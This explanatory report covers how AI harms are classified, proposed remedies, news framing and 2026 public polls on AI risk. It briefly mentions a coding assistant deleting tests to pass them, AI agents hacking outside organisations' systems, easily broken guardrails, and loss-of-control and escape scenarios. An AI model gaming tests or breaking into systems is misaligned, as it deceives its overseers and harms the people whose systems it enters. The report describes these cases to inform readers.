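# AI risks in public debate: which harms people put first and what is proposed against them

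## What harms are attributed to advanced AI, and what kinds of remedy are proposed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means machines and software that perform tasks for which people normally need intelligence. Most of the current debate about its dangers is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, builds the most capable of these models. These companies are usually called "frontier developers".

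The harms that people attribute to advanced AI range from lost jobs and fraud to biological weapons and human extinction. "Public debate" here means news coverage, opinion polls, open letters, and the statements of companies and politicians. Expert surveys and technical reports are separate from this debate but matter to it because journalists and politicians quote them.

### Risk, likelihood and severity

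Writers on AI use the word "risk" in at least two senses. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) follows the Society for Risk Analysis and counts as a risk any "possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" that comes with developing or deploying AI. Under this looser definition, any harm that could happen qualifies, so a long list of AI risks is no guide to which harms deserve attention and resources first.

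Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period, under stated assumptions about what people do to prevent it. A constant 10% chance per year comes to about 41% over five years, so readers can misjudge a figure by a factor of four if the period isn't given. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in deaths, in money, or in damage that is hard to count, such as lost privacy. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss. A certain loss of $1 billion to fraud and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster have the same expected loss, though many people would put the disaster first because recovery from it would be slower and less sure.

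Present harms are those already on record, such as fraud, biased decisions and privacy loss. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and each study sets its own threshold for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of 272 experts that counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic. Existential risk is much narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An event could exceed that survey's threshold many times over without coming close to either outcome.

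### How researchers sort the harms

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partner institutions maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from existing lists. By the March 2026 edition, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks. They adapted an existing classification to fit the entries and placed 1,506 of them in it. The others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. They built the database partly because different documents use the same word for different things. In one document, "privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, and in another to a government watching its citizens.

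The result is a set of seven domains with 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Illustration from everyday life |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | A hiring tool gives lower scores to women with the same qualifications as men |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems | A chatbot repeats a stranger's home address from its training data |
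| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | A chatbot confidently gives the wrong dose for a medicine |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A caller with a cloned voice poses as a grandchild and asks for money |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | A lonely user leans on a companion app and stops seeing friends |
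| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | An illustrator loses commissions to an image generator |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | A coding assistant, told to make a program pass its tests, deletes the tests |

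The deleted tests are a mild case of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The extreme that worries people most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Both fall in the seventh domain, which also includes ordinary reliability failures.

Few frameworks cover the whole field, and the average one in the repository mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains. More than three quarters of the frameworks discuss AI system safety, whereas only 7% mention multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. These percentages measure how often frameworks discuss a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record the likelihood or severity of any entry, so the repository can serve as a checklist but does not rank the risks. They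 also have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort a new risk in the same way.

Slattery and colleagues also classify the same entries by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, while the rest are unclear or a product of both. Intentional and unintentional harms each account for 35%. This even split is a reason to doubt that any single type of remedy will be enough, since a filter against criminals does little to prevent accidents.

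The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a shorter list. It is the second edition of a review that governments set in motion at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, with guidance from over 100 experts, and it sorts harms by the way they come about:

- **Malicious use:** criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
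- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which follow from wide use of AI across society even if every system works as intended.

Most of this fits into the MIT domains. The largest difference is that the 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. Bengio and colleagues confined the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't imply that those harms are less serious. The three groups are still not a full inventory of harms, and they include no section on discriminatory hiring tools, for example.

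The two schemes also differ on what counts as a harm. The MIT classification lists weak governance and competition between developers as risks in their own right, while Bengio and colleagues treat slow institutions and commercial pressure as obstacles to managing risk and discuss them in a separate chapter. The term "systemic risk" can also be confusing, because in the European Union's AI Act it refers to large-scale harm from highly capable models, not to harm through widespread use.

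These categories overlap. If someone with little training uses a chatbot to work out how to grow a dangerous pathogen as a weapon, the case fits equally well under two categories in the MIT scheme. It is malicious use because the person intends to kill, and it falls under dangerous capabilities, in the seventh domain, because the model was able to help. Bengio and colleagues classify it only as malicious use.

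The remedy people propose depends on how they label the harm. Those who see it as a crime will want companies to vet users and close suspicious accounts, while those who see it as a dangerous capability will want developers to measure the model's uplift before release, meaning how much better people perform the task with AI than with the tools they already had. Developers have drawn on both ideas. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Because the harm fits both labels, anyone who adds up harms by domain will count it twice.

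### What the proposed remedies look like

A mitigation, or remedy, is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Taken strictly, that definition would include only measures that work, but the paper states that its classification does not evaluate effectiveness or cost.

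Researchers extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks dated 2023 to 2025, including guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a British government list of practices for frontier developers, and a Californian bill. They tried using language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes omitted, merged or invented measures, so they returned to doing it by hand. They sorted the measures into four categories with 23 subcategories, and 16 measures fit none of them.

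| Category | Measures | What it covers | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | How an organisation tests, releases and monitors its systems | Testing and auditing (127); data governance (57) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Who in an organisation decides about risk and answers for it | Risk management (125); board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | What an organisation discloses, and whom it allows to check | Risk disclosure (44); system documentation (37) |
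| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Engineering that protects a model or constrains its behaviour | Safety engineering (38); model and infrastructure security (32) |

Testing and auditing, the most common subcategory, includes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), standard benchmark tests, payments to outsiders who report faults, and third-party audits, in which an outside body examines the system or the company. The field's vocabulary is unsettled, even to some people who work in it. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Saeri and colleagues cite, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

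The counts depend partly on how finely each document divides its recommendations, since splitting one into five raises the total without proposing anything more. NIST's guidance supplied 203 of the 831 measures and the British list 170, together 45% of the total, while the Californian bill supplied 10. How often a type of measure appears also does not show how important it is. Only nine measures concern model alignment, the technical work of making AI systems follow human intentions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the same scan, describes this as a surprising gap, given alignment's importance to catastrophic and existential risks. Many of the measures do not name the harm they are supposed to prevent, which makes it hard to choose between them.

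The scan also looked only for steps that organisations could take, and the frameworks it found were mostly written with developers of the most advanced systems in mind, so there is no subcategory for a tax on automation or a treaty between states. The closest measure to a remedy for job loss is societal impact assessment, in which a company might estimate its effect on employment, but the assessment provides nothing to people who lose their jobs.

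The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps laws and policies in a separate collection. Its summary of the expert survey lists regulation, legal liability, mandatory insurance, competition policy, labour protections and international coordination as public measures. Bengio and colleagues add "societal resilience", which means preparing to absorb and recover from harms that prevention fails to stop. One of their examples is stronger protection for critical infrastructure.

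### Three yardsticks for a remedy

Scope, feasibility and evidence make it possible to compare measures as unlike as a software filter and a treaty.

**Scope** is the set of harms and actors that a measure covers. For example, a legal duty to test whether models can help with biological weapons covers one harm and only the companies subject to the law. It does not address biased hiring tools, or a developer abroad who publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

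**Feasibility** covers three separate questions: whether a measure is technically possible, politically attainable, and enforceable. An open-weight model cannot technically be recalled after release, because copies are already on other people's computers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have set safety requirements for models that cost more than $100 million to train, failed politically when the governor vetoed it. Voluntary commitments are hard to enforce, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

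**Evidence** is support for the claim that a measure works, and some kinds are stronger than others. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the measure, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the measure. Observational studies compare people or companies that already differ, so the difference in outcomes may have other causes. Laboratory tests show what happens under controlled conditions, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe such an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and risk in the real world. Expert judgement is weaker than these, and analogy is the weakest, as when someone argues that AI needs mandatory standards because aviation and medicines have them.

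This order is a rule of thumb. A large, careful observational study can provide stronger evidence than a small trial, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may draw on several grades of evidence at once. People can also easily mistake evidence about a harm for evidence about its remedy. For example, voice-cloning fraud is well documented, but that doesn't show that any given countermeasure works.

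The higher grades of evidence are largely unattainable for the gravest harms. Researchers cannot ask trial participants to build a biological weapon, so they test harmless procedures and infer the risk from the results. This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. Weak evidence is a reason to make modest claims about a remedy, and perhaps to prefer remedies that are easy to reverse, but it does not show that the harm is unlikely.

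### A worked example

A constructed example shows how the yardsticks combine. Suppose that AI developers together create a 10% risk of some disaster over ten years. A new rule covers 80% of developers, half of those obey it, and it halves the risk from each developer that obeys. The rule then changes the behaviour of 40% of developers (0.8 × 0.5) and removes half of their contribution, which is 20% of the total:

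10% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8%

If a rule halves the risk from developers who obey it, but covers only 80% of developers and only half of those obey, it lowers a 10% overall risk by a fifth, to 8%. The coverage figure reflects the rule's scope, the share that obeys depends on feasibility, and the claim that the rule halves the risk is only as good as the evidence for it. Extending the rule to every developer, with half still disobeying, would lower the risk to 7.5%, while full obedience among the developers already covered would lower it to 6%.

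The arithmetic rests on four simplifying assumptions. The first is that every developer is equally dangerous, when the companies that obey a rule may well be the careful ones. If the obedient 40% produced only a tenth of the original risk, the total would fall only to 9.5%. The second is that customers and researchers do not move to developers outside the rule. Such moves would cancel part of the gain. The third is that two disasters never coincide, so the developers' shares of the risk can simply be added. This matters little at such low probabilities, since with ten equal and independent developers the exact answer is about 8.1%. The fourth is that the halving is known. If the evidence supports only a range, from no effect to a halving, then the total is also a range, from 8% to 10%.

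## Which harms do the news media and prominent commentators emphasise?

Newspaper editors have to choose which AI risks to cover, and communication researchers describe two ways these choices affect readers. Agenda setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important. A harm that is in the news every week comes to seem more pressing than one that rarely appears. Framing is the effect of how a journalist presents an issue, through the choice of aspects, words, images and sources. For example, when police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition match, one reporter may write about faulty software and another about careless policing or racial discrimination.

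Neither effect is automatic. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen point out in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) that readers rarely adopt a frame exactly as they find it, because their education, values and experience of the subject affect what they take from it. Newsrooms and institutions also influence each other, since policymakers read the leading papers and journalists depend on governments and companies for information. A count of articles is therefore good evidence of what journalists covered but much weaker evidence of what the public believes. Like the counts in the MIT repository, it does not show how likely or severe a harm is.

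### What English-language news covered from 2022 to 2024

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the negative effects of AI described in news articles. They searched GDELT, a global news database, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "predictive policing" in English-language online articles from six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. They then used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative effects, and assign each one to one of the seven domains of the MIT risk repository. They found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 articles.

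The table gives the percentage of those articles that report at least one harm in each domain. An article can report harms in several domains, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The "All six" column pools the paper's country counts.

| Domain | All six | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
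| Malicious actors and misuse | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm comes first overall, but mainly because American outlets supplied almost two thirds of the articles. In the other five countries combined, malicious use leads by 37% to 34%, and only South Africa, like the United States, puts socioeconomic and environmental harm ahead of it. The choice of outlets may also affect the ranking. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* account for about a quarter of the American articles, and business titles are likely to write about jobs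 and markets.

The leading domain is also very broad and includes job loss, weak regulation and environmental damage. Allaham and colleagues report results only for whole domains, so it is unclear how much of the 36% concerns jobs, or how often journalists wrote about human extinction, which is grouped with everyday software failures under AI system safety.

Human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI, comes last in every country. Its low share is less certain than the others because the model's labels agreed least with the researchers' own in this domain, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.90 on average, where 1 is perfect. The share may also be out of date, since press reports of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots have since become numerous enough to have their own review, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*.

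Academics rank the harms differently from the news media. Allaham and colleagues note that 71% of the academic documents behind the MIT repository mention malicious use, making it the third most common domain there, while it ranks second in the news. Misinformation ranks seventh and last among the academic documents, at 46%, but in the news it is nearly level with AI system safety in fourth place. The academic and news percentages are not comparable, because a framework is meant to list many risks and a news article may report a single event. The difference in order still fits Allaham and colleagues' explanation that researchers often start from the technical system, while journalists start from tangible effects on society.

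The study has a serious sampling problem. Allaham and colleagues could scrape only 31,252 (17.5%) of the 178,172 web addresses left after they filtered out aggregators and press-release sites. The other pages had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up. If subscription newspapers cover different harms from free sites, including the missing pages could change the ranking.

The national figures are even less reliable. The *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71% of the 266 Israeli articles, and the *Daily Maverick* supplied 72% of the 206 South African ones. In statistical tests, coverage varied between countries by more than chance would explain in every domain except privacy and security, but those tests treat articles as independent, and articles from a single newsroom are not. The sample is also limited to English, which excludes most of the languages in which Indians and South Africans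 read the news.

### Left- and right-leaning outlets in the United States

Allaham and colleagues grouped the American articles by their outlets' ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets on a scale from left to right. Right-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harm in 26% of their articles, compared with 35% to 40% for every other group, including the centre-right. They covered malicious use more often than left-leaning outlets did (43% against 36%), as well as discrimination and toxicity (36% against 25%).

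In these articles, the American right and left mean different things by discrimination, so the right's higher percentage does not show that it worries more about the same harm. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT gave answers slanted against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. Coverage of malicious use was split in a similar way. Right-leaning outlets described officials using AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets described its use to "elevate extremist content".

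The language was less partisan in other domains, though the emphasis still differed. On AI system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products and guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The two sides were most alike on misinformation, which appeared in 22% of left-leaning and 21% of right-leaning articles. Both worried about its effect on elections.

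This matters for remedies because two politicians who both promise to end "AI bias" can want opposite rules. However, the "right" group has only about 460 articles, and 430 of them come from five sites: Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post. Fox Business counts as centre-right, so it is not in this group. The finding therefore describes a few partisan websites better than it describes conservative journalism in general.

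### Is the coverage alarmist?

About 40% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues scraped reported a negative effect of AI. Other researchers have measured tone directly, with conflicting results.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, analysed 293,729 mainstream articles from around the world, dated January 2022 to July 2025. A machine-learning model labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and fewer than 30% were negative. By contrast, a 2024 article by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage was declining. These findings come from a summary, *Anita Gohdes* (2024), published by the Hertie School, the Berlin university where one of Gilardi's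 co-authors teaches. A global study of headlines, cited in *The guarded engagement loop*, found that most were neutral and that negative headlines outnumbered positive ones.

These results can all be right, since the researchers used different articles, periods and methods. Tone is also a poor measure of attention to harm. In the European data, much of the good news was about start-ups receiving investment or winning prizes, and the bad news included insolvencies, which people would not list among the dangers of AI.

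More alarming stories were common in a separate set of 4,813 articles from sites that fact-checkers or the European Union's diplomatic service had flagged as possible sources of false information. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found claims in these articles about an AI "apocalypse" and millions of lost jobs. However, the category is loose, since it includes *The Nation*, a long-established American magazine.

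National trends also differ. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes a shift from concern to optimism in Chile after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published before the launch. They found a cautious tone and more coverage of everyday uses of AI than of speculative futures.

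Coverage has risen and then fallen. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues counted fewer than 1,000 mainstream articles a month in 2022 and a twelvefold increase by June 2023, but by March 2025 the monthly figure had nearly halved. Their data are the most recent of these sets and end in July 2025, so none of these studies measures whether coverage shifted after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in summer 2026. A ranking based on articles from 2022 to 2024 could well understate the attention that loss of control receives now.

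### Four narratives and three debates

Counts by topic leave out the larger story into which a writer fits a harm. Gilardi and colleagues identified four such narratives about AI:

- **Existential risk:** future systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results that might include extinction.
- **Effective accelerationism:** developers should move fast, because AI will help to solve global problems and the risks are minimal.
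- **Real, immediate societal risks:** deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculative dangers.
- **Balanced risks:** governments should address present and existential risks together.

Each narrative about AI's harms implies certain remedies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), an analysis of how such narratives constrain governments, connects warnings about existential risk with calls for technical alignment research and global containment. Those who focus on present harms tend to link them to power and inequality, which technical work on models would not fix.

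Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the disagreements that give rise to narratives like these. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, up to April 2023. Software grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics, such as bias, job replacement and existential risk. The researchers then discussed the topics with 44 people who work in AI, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times. From this material they identified three debates.

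The debate over *method* is about how to build AI. Experts write the rules for a top-down system, while a bottom-up system, such as a large language model, learns from data. Developers improve bottom-up systems mostly by adding data and computing power. Enthusiasts associate this approach with rapid progress, but critics associate it with bias absorbed from the data and with future systems that nobody fully understands.

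The debate over *mind* is about whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker, which affects who gets the blame. Several interviewees insisted that a tool cannot be biased and blamed the data or the people who gave the orders. Others thought that users would inevitably treat a humanlike system as a person, which can put their mental health at risk.

The debate over *morality* is about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, a question people have since raised in open letters to governments and companies. Interviewees who took up moral questions tended to stress only the benefits or only the risks. One said he stopped listening when he heard words like "catastrophic". Others saw ethics as already settled or as someone else's job.

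Anthis and colleagues do not rank harms or make claims about what causes people to hold these views. They recruited English-speaking interviewees, mostly men, through LinkedIn, and one researcher coded the interviews. The study is useful here mainly because it explains why people can accept the same facts about a harm and still disagree about the remedy. For example, someone who sees a chatbot as a tool will probably want rules for its users, while someone who sees it as an agent may want limits on what developers build.

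### Who gets quoted, and what they stand to gain

The news carries the views of company heads, prominent scientists, campaigners and politicians, among others, and all four groups took part in the 2023 argument over whether AI could cause human extinction. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who is now the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit that November.

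Warnings of an AI catastrophe soon drew a backlash. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later *The Washington Post* called the danger purely hypothetical and quoted critics who compared such claims to religion. The *Nature* editors were partly concerned that dramatic warnings draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi looked for this effect in experiments and did not find it (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

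Commentators on all sides accuse their opponents of having a vested interest. Gilardi and colleagues warn that narratives about AI may reflect commercial, political, social or normative interests, and that dominant narratives can push aside less publicised concerns. Commercial influence is easiest to document in reassuring coverage. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI product were its own developers or vendors. They also cite earlier research on British coverage, which critics said played down the risks because of business influence on journalists.

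Warnings can serve commercial interests too. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when someone calls for strict rules because superintelligence is coming, investors may hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start the company. This single anecdote concerns an unintended effect of a sincere warning and does not show that executives exaggerate danger to sell products. Some signatories of the 2023 statement, including Bengio, were university researchers, so a sales motive could not explain every signature.

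The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists and technologists in the private sector complain of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots", though these critics have a stake in favourable coverage. The same article cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that reporters emphasise claims about extinction because frightening stories attract readers. When she asked prominent AI journalists about this for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, one said that people intuitively understand that AI could do far more than Facebook ever could, and another said that few earlier technologies had seemed to threaten human existence.

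Politicians gain when AI harms are framed in ways that suit causes they already support. Allaham and colleagues observe that right-leaning outlets described AI harms in terms of free speech and a culture war, themes that right-wing politicians also promote. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes coverage of AI in three newspapers as a continuing power struggle among governments, corporations, experts and citizens. All three papers often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

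A speaker's interests are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but they do not determine whether a claim is true. A company head who plays down job losses or warns of catastrophe may be right.

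## What does the public fear most, and what does it want done?

News coverage is weak evidence of what people believe, so pollsters ask them directly. American pollsters did this repeatedly in September and October 2026. Two to three months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into another company's systems, and during the polling the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. The polls consistently found widespread worry, but their results varied much more on which harm people put first, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

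### Five risks, rated one at a time

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. It recruits its panel by random sampling, and the margin of error for the full sample is 2 percentage points. Respondents rated several possible consequences of AI separately, and the table gives the percentage who saw a "high risk" of each, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

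| Risk | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | majority | majority | majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65 | majority | majority | majority |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

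Hacking may lead partly because of the summer's break-ins. Second place is uncertain because only 3 points separate job losses from lost decision-making, and the margin of error rises to 2.8 points for questions that Ipsos asked only half the sample.

None of these five risks concerns privacy or elections, but both rank high in surveys that include them. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll, published in April, in which 63% of voters said that AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Chapman University in California regularly surveys Americans about their fears, from illness to war. In the latest edition, with data from spring 2026, AI "harming the political process" ranked third among all fears, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and AI replacing people at work was lower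 but still in the top 25, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Hacking, privacy or politics can therefore be the top AI concern, depending on which risks the pollster lists.

Two September polls compared worry about people using AI to do harm with worry about AI causing harm on its own. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more Americans worried that people would use the models to do harm. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, ranked the two worries the same way. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about human misuse than about future AI threatening humanity.

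### Britain and fifteen countries

The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults in Britain between 16 and 29 April for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Of these, 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and so cause widespread unemployment, and 22% thought the losses would come fast enough to cause civil unrest. About two-thirds expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. The survey was about work, so it cannot show whether Britons fear job losses more than hacking or fraud.

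Pollsters survey Americans about AI far more often than people in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The British research firm Public First included all three regions in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears.

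The United States and Canada had the largest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic country, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, where people often expected AI to bring economic growth and wider opportunity. GZERO Media does not break down specific fears by country, and people who are optimistic about AI's effect on society can still strongly fear a particular harm, such as fraud. The rankings of harms in this debate are therefore largely American.

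### How the question changes the ranking

Two fair questions can get very different answers, as a hypothetical example shows. In it, 100 people give ratings that match the Ipsos results exactly. A pollster then asks each of them to name, without a list, the one AI harm that worries them most. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Harm | Rate it a high risk | Name it first |
|---|---|---|
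| Hacking | 73 | 22 |
| Job losses | 65 | 38 |
| Losing the ability to decide | 62 | 14 |
| Inequality | 54 | 8 |
| Extinction | 33 | 3 |
| Something else, or nothing | not offered | 15 |

The ratings add up to 287, so the average person calls almost three of the harms a high risk. When each person can name only one first choice, job losses overtake hacking. Of the 33 people who rate extinction a high risk, 30 put something else first, perhaps because it seems nearer or more certain. A newspaper could therefore correctly report either that a third of the public sees a high risk of extinction or that only 3% consider it the main danger. If the pollster had asked people to choose from the five listed harms, the 15 in the last row would have had to pick one or decline, and some of the five figures would have risen without any change in what people fear.

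A real poll showed a similar pattern. The magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both. Voters were choosing among all political issues, not just AI harms. The "don't care" in the title overstates the result, since a voter may leave AI off a list of two because other problems are more urgent, or because no candidate seems likely to do anything about it.

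People also mention fewer worries when they have to think of them unaided. In August, pollsters asked 1,000 US adults about building data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, and had them explain any opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a general distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% utility bills. When a different pollster named minimising environmental harm as a possible aim of government AI policy, most adults called it highly important.

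Small changes in which answers a pollster counts can affect the results as much as the type of question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a September Politico poll that asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The table compares its results with other polls on extinction.

| Source | Time of poll (2026) | Answer counted | Share |
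|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Landymore (Politico poll) | September | At least a "moderate" chance | about two-thirds |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | "High risk" | 33% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Likely | 27% |
| Landymore (Politico poll) | September | "Almost certain" | 17% |

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be "concerned" about it without calling it likely. The Politico figures also don't show that a majority is "terrified", because someone can see a moderate chance of a disaster without feeling terror. None of these polls asked for a probability over a stated period, so their results aren't comparable to the percentages that AI researchers give in surveys.

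Finally, people in these polls worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. In the British survey, 69% of workers worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI, but only 38% worried about losing their own job. Similarly, 60% of the public thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, while 27% thought it had damaged their own. The gap was smaller in the Ipsos poll, where 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally. A worker may be right to think that other people's jobs are in more danger, but a headline about fears for "society" will usually report a higher number than one about people's own lives.

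### Differences by party and age

In the Ipsos results, the three risks with full party figures come in the same order for Democrats and Republicans. Their levels of worry differ, most of all about inequality, where the parties are 30 points apart. This fits the news coverage, in which right-leaning American outlets reported socioeconomic harm less often than other outlets, but it does not show whether the outlets shape their readers' views or follow them.

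Democrats usually worry more than Republicans about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. But Republicans were more concerned about misleading political content made with AI when Sacred Heart University and GreatBlue Research polled voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the midterm elections of 3 November. More than 75% of Republicans were concerned, compared with 69% of Democrats, according to WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026).

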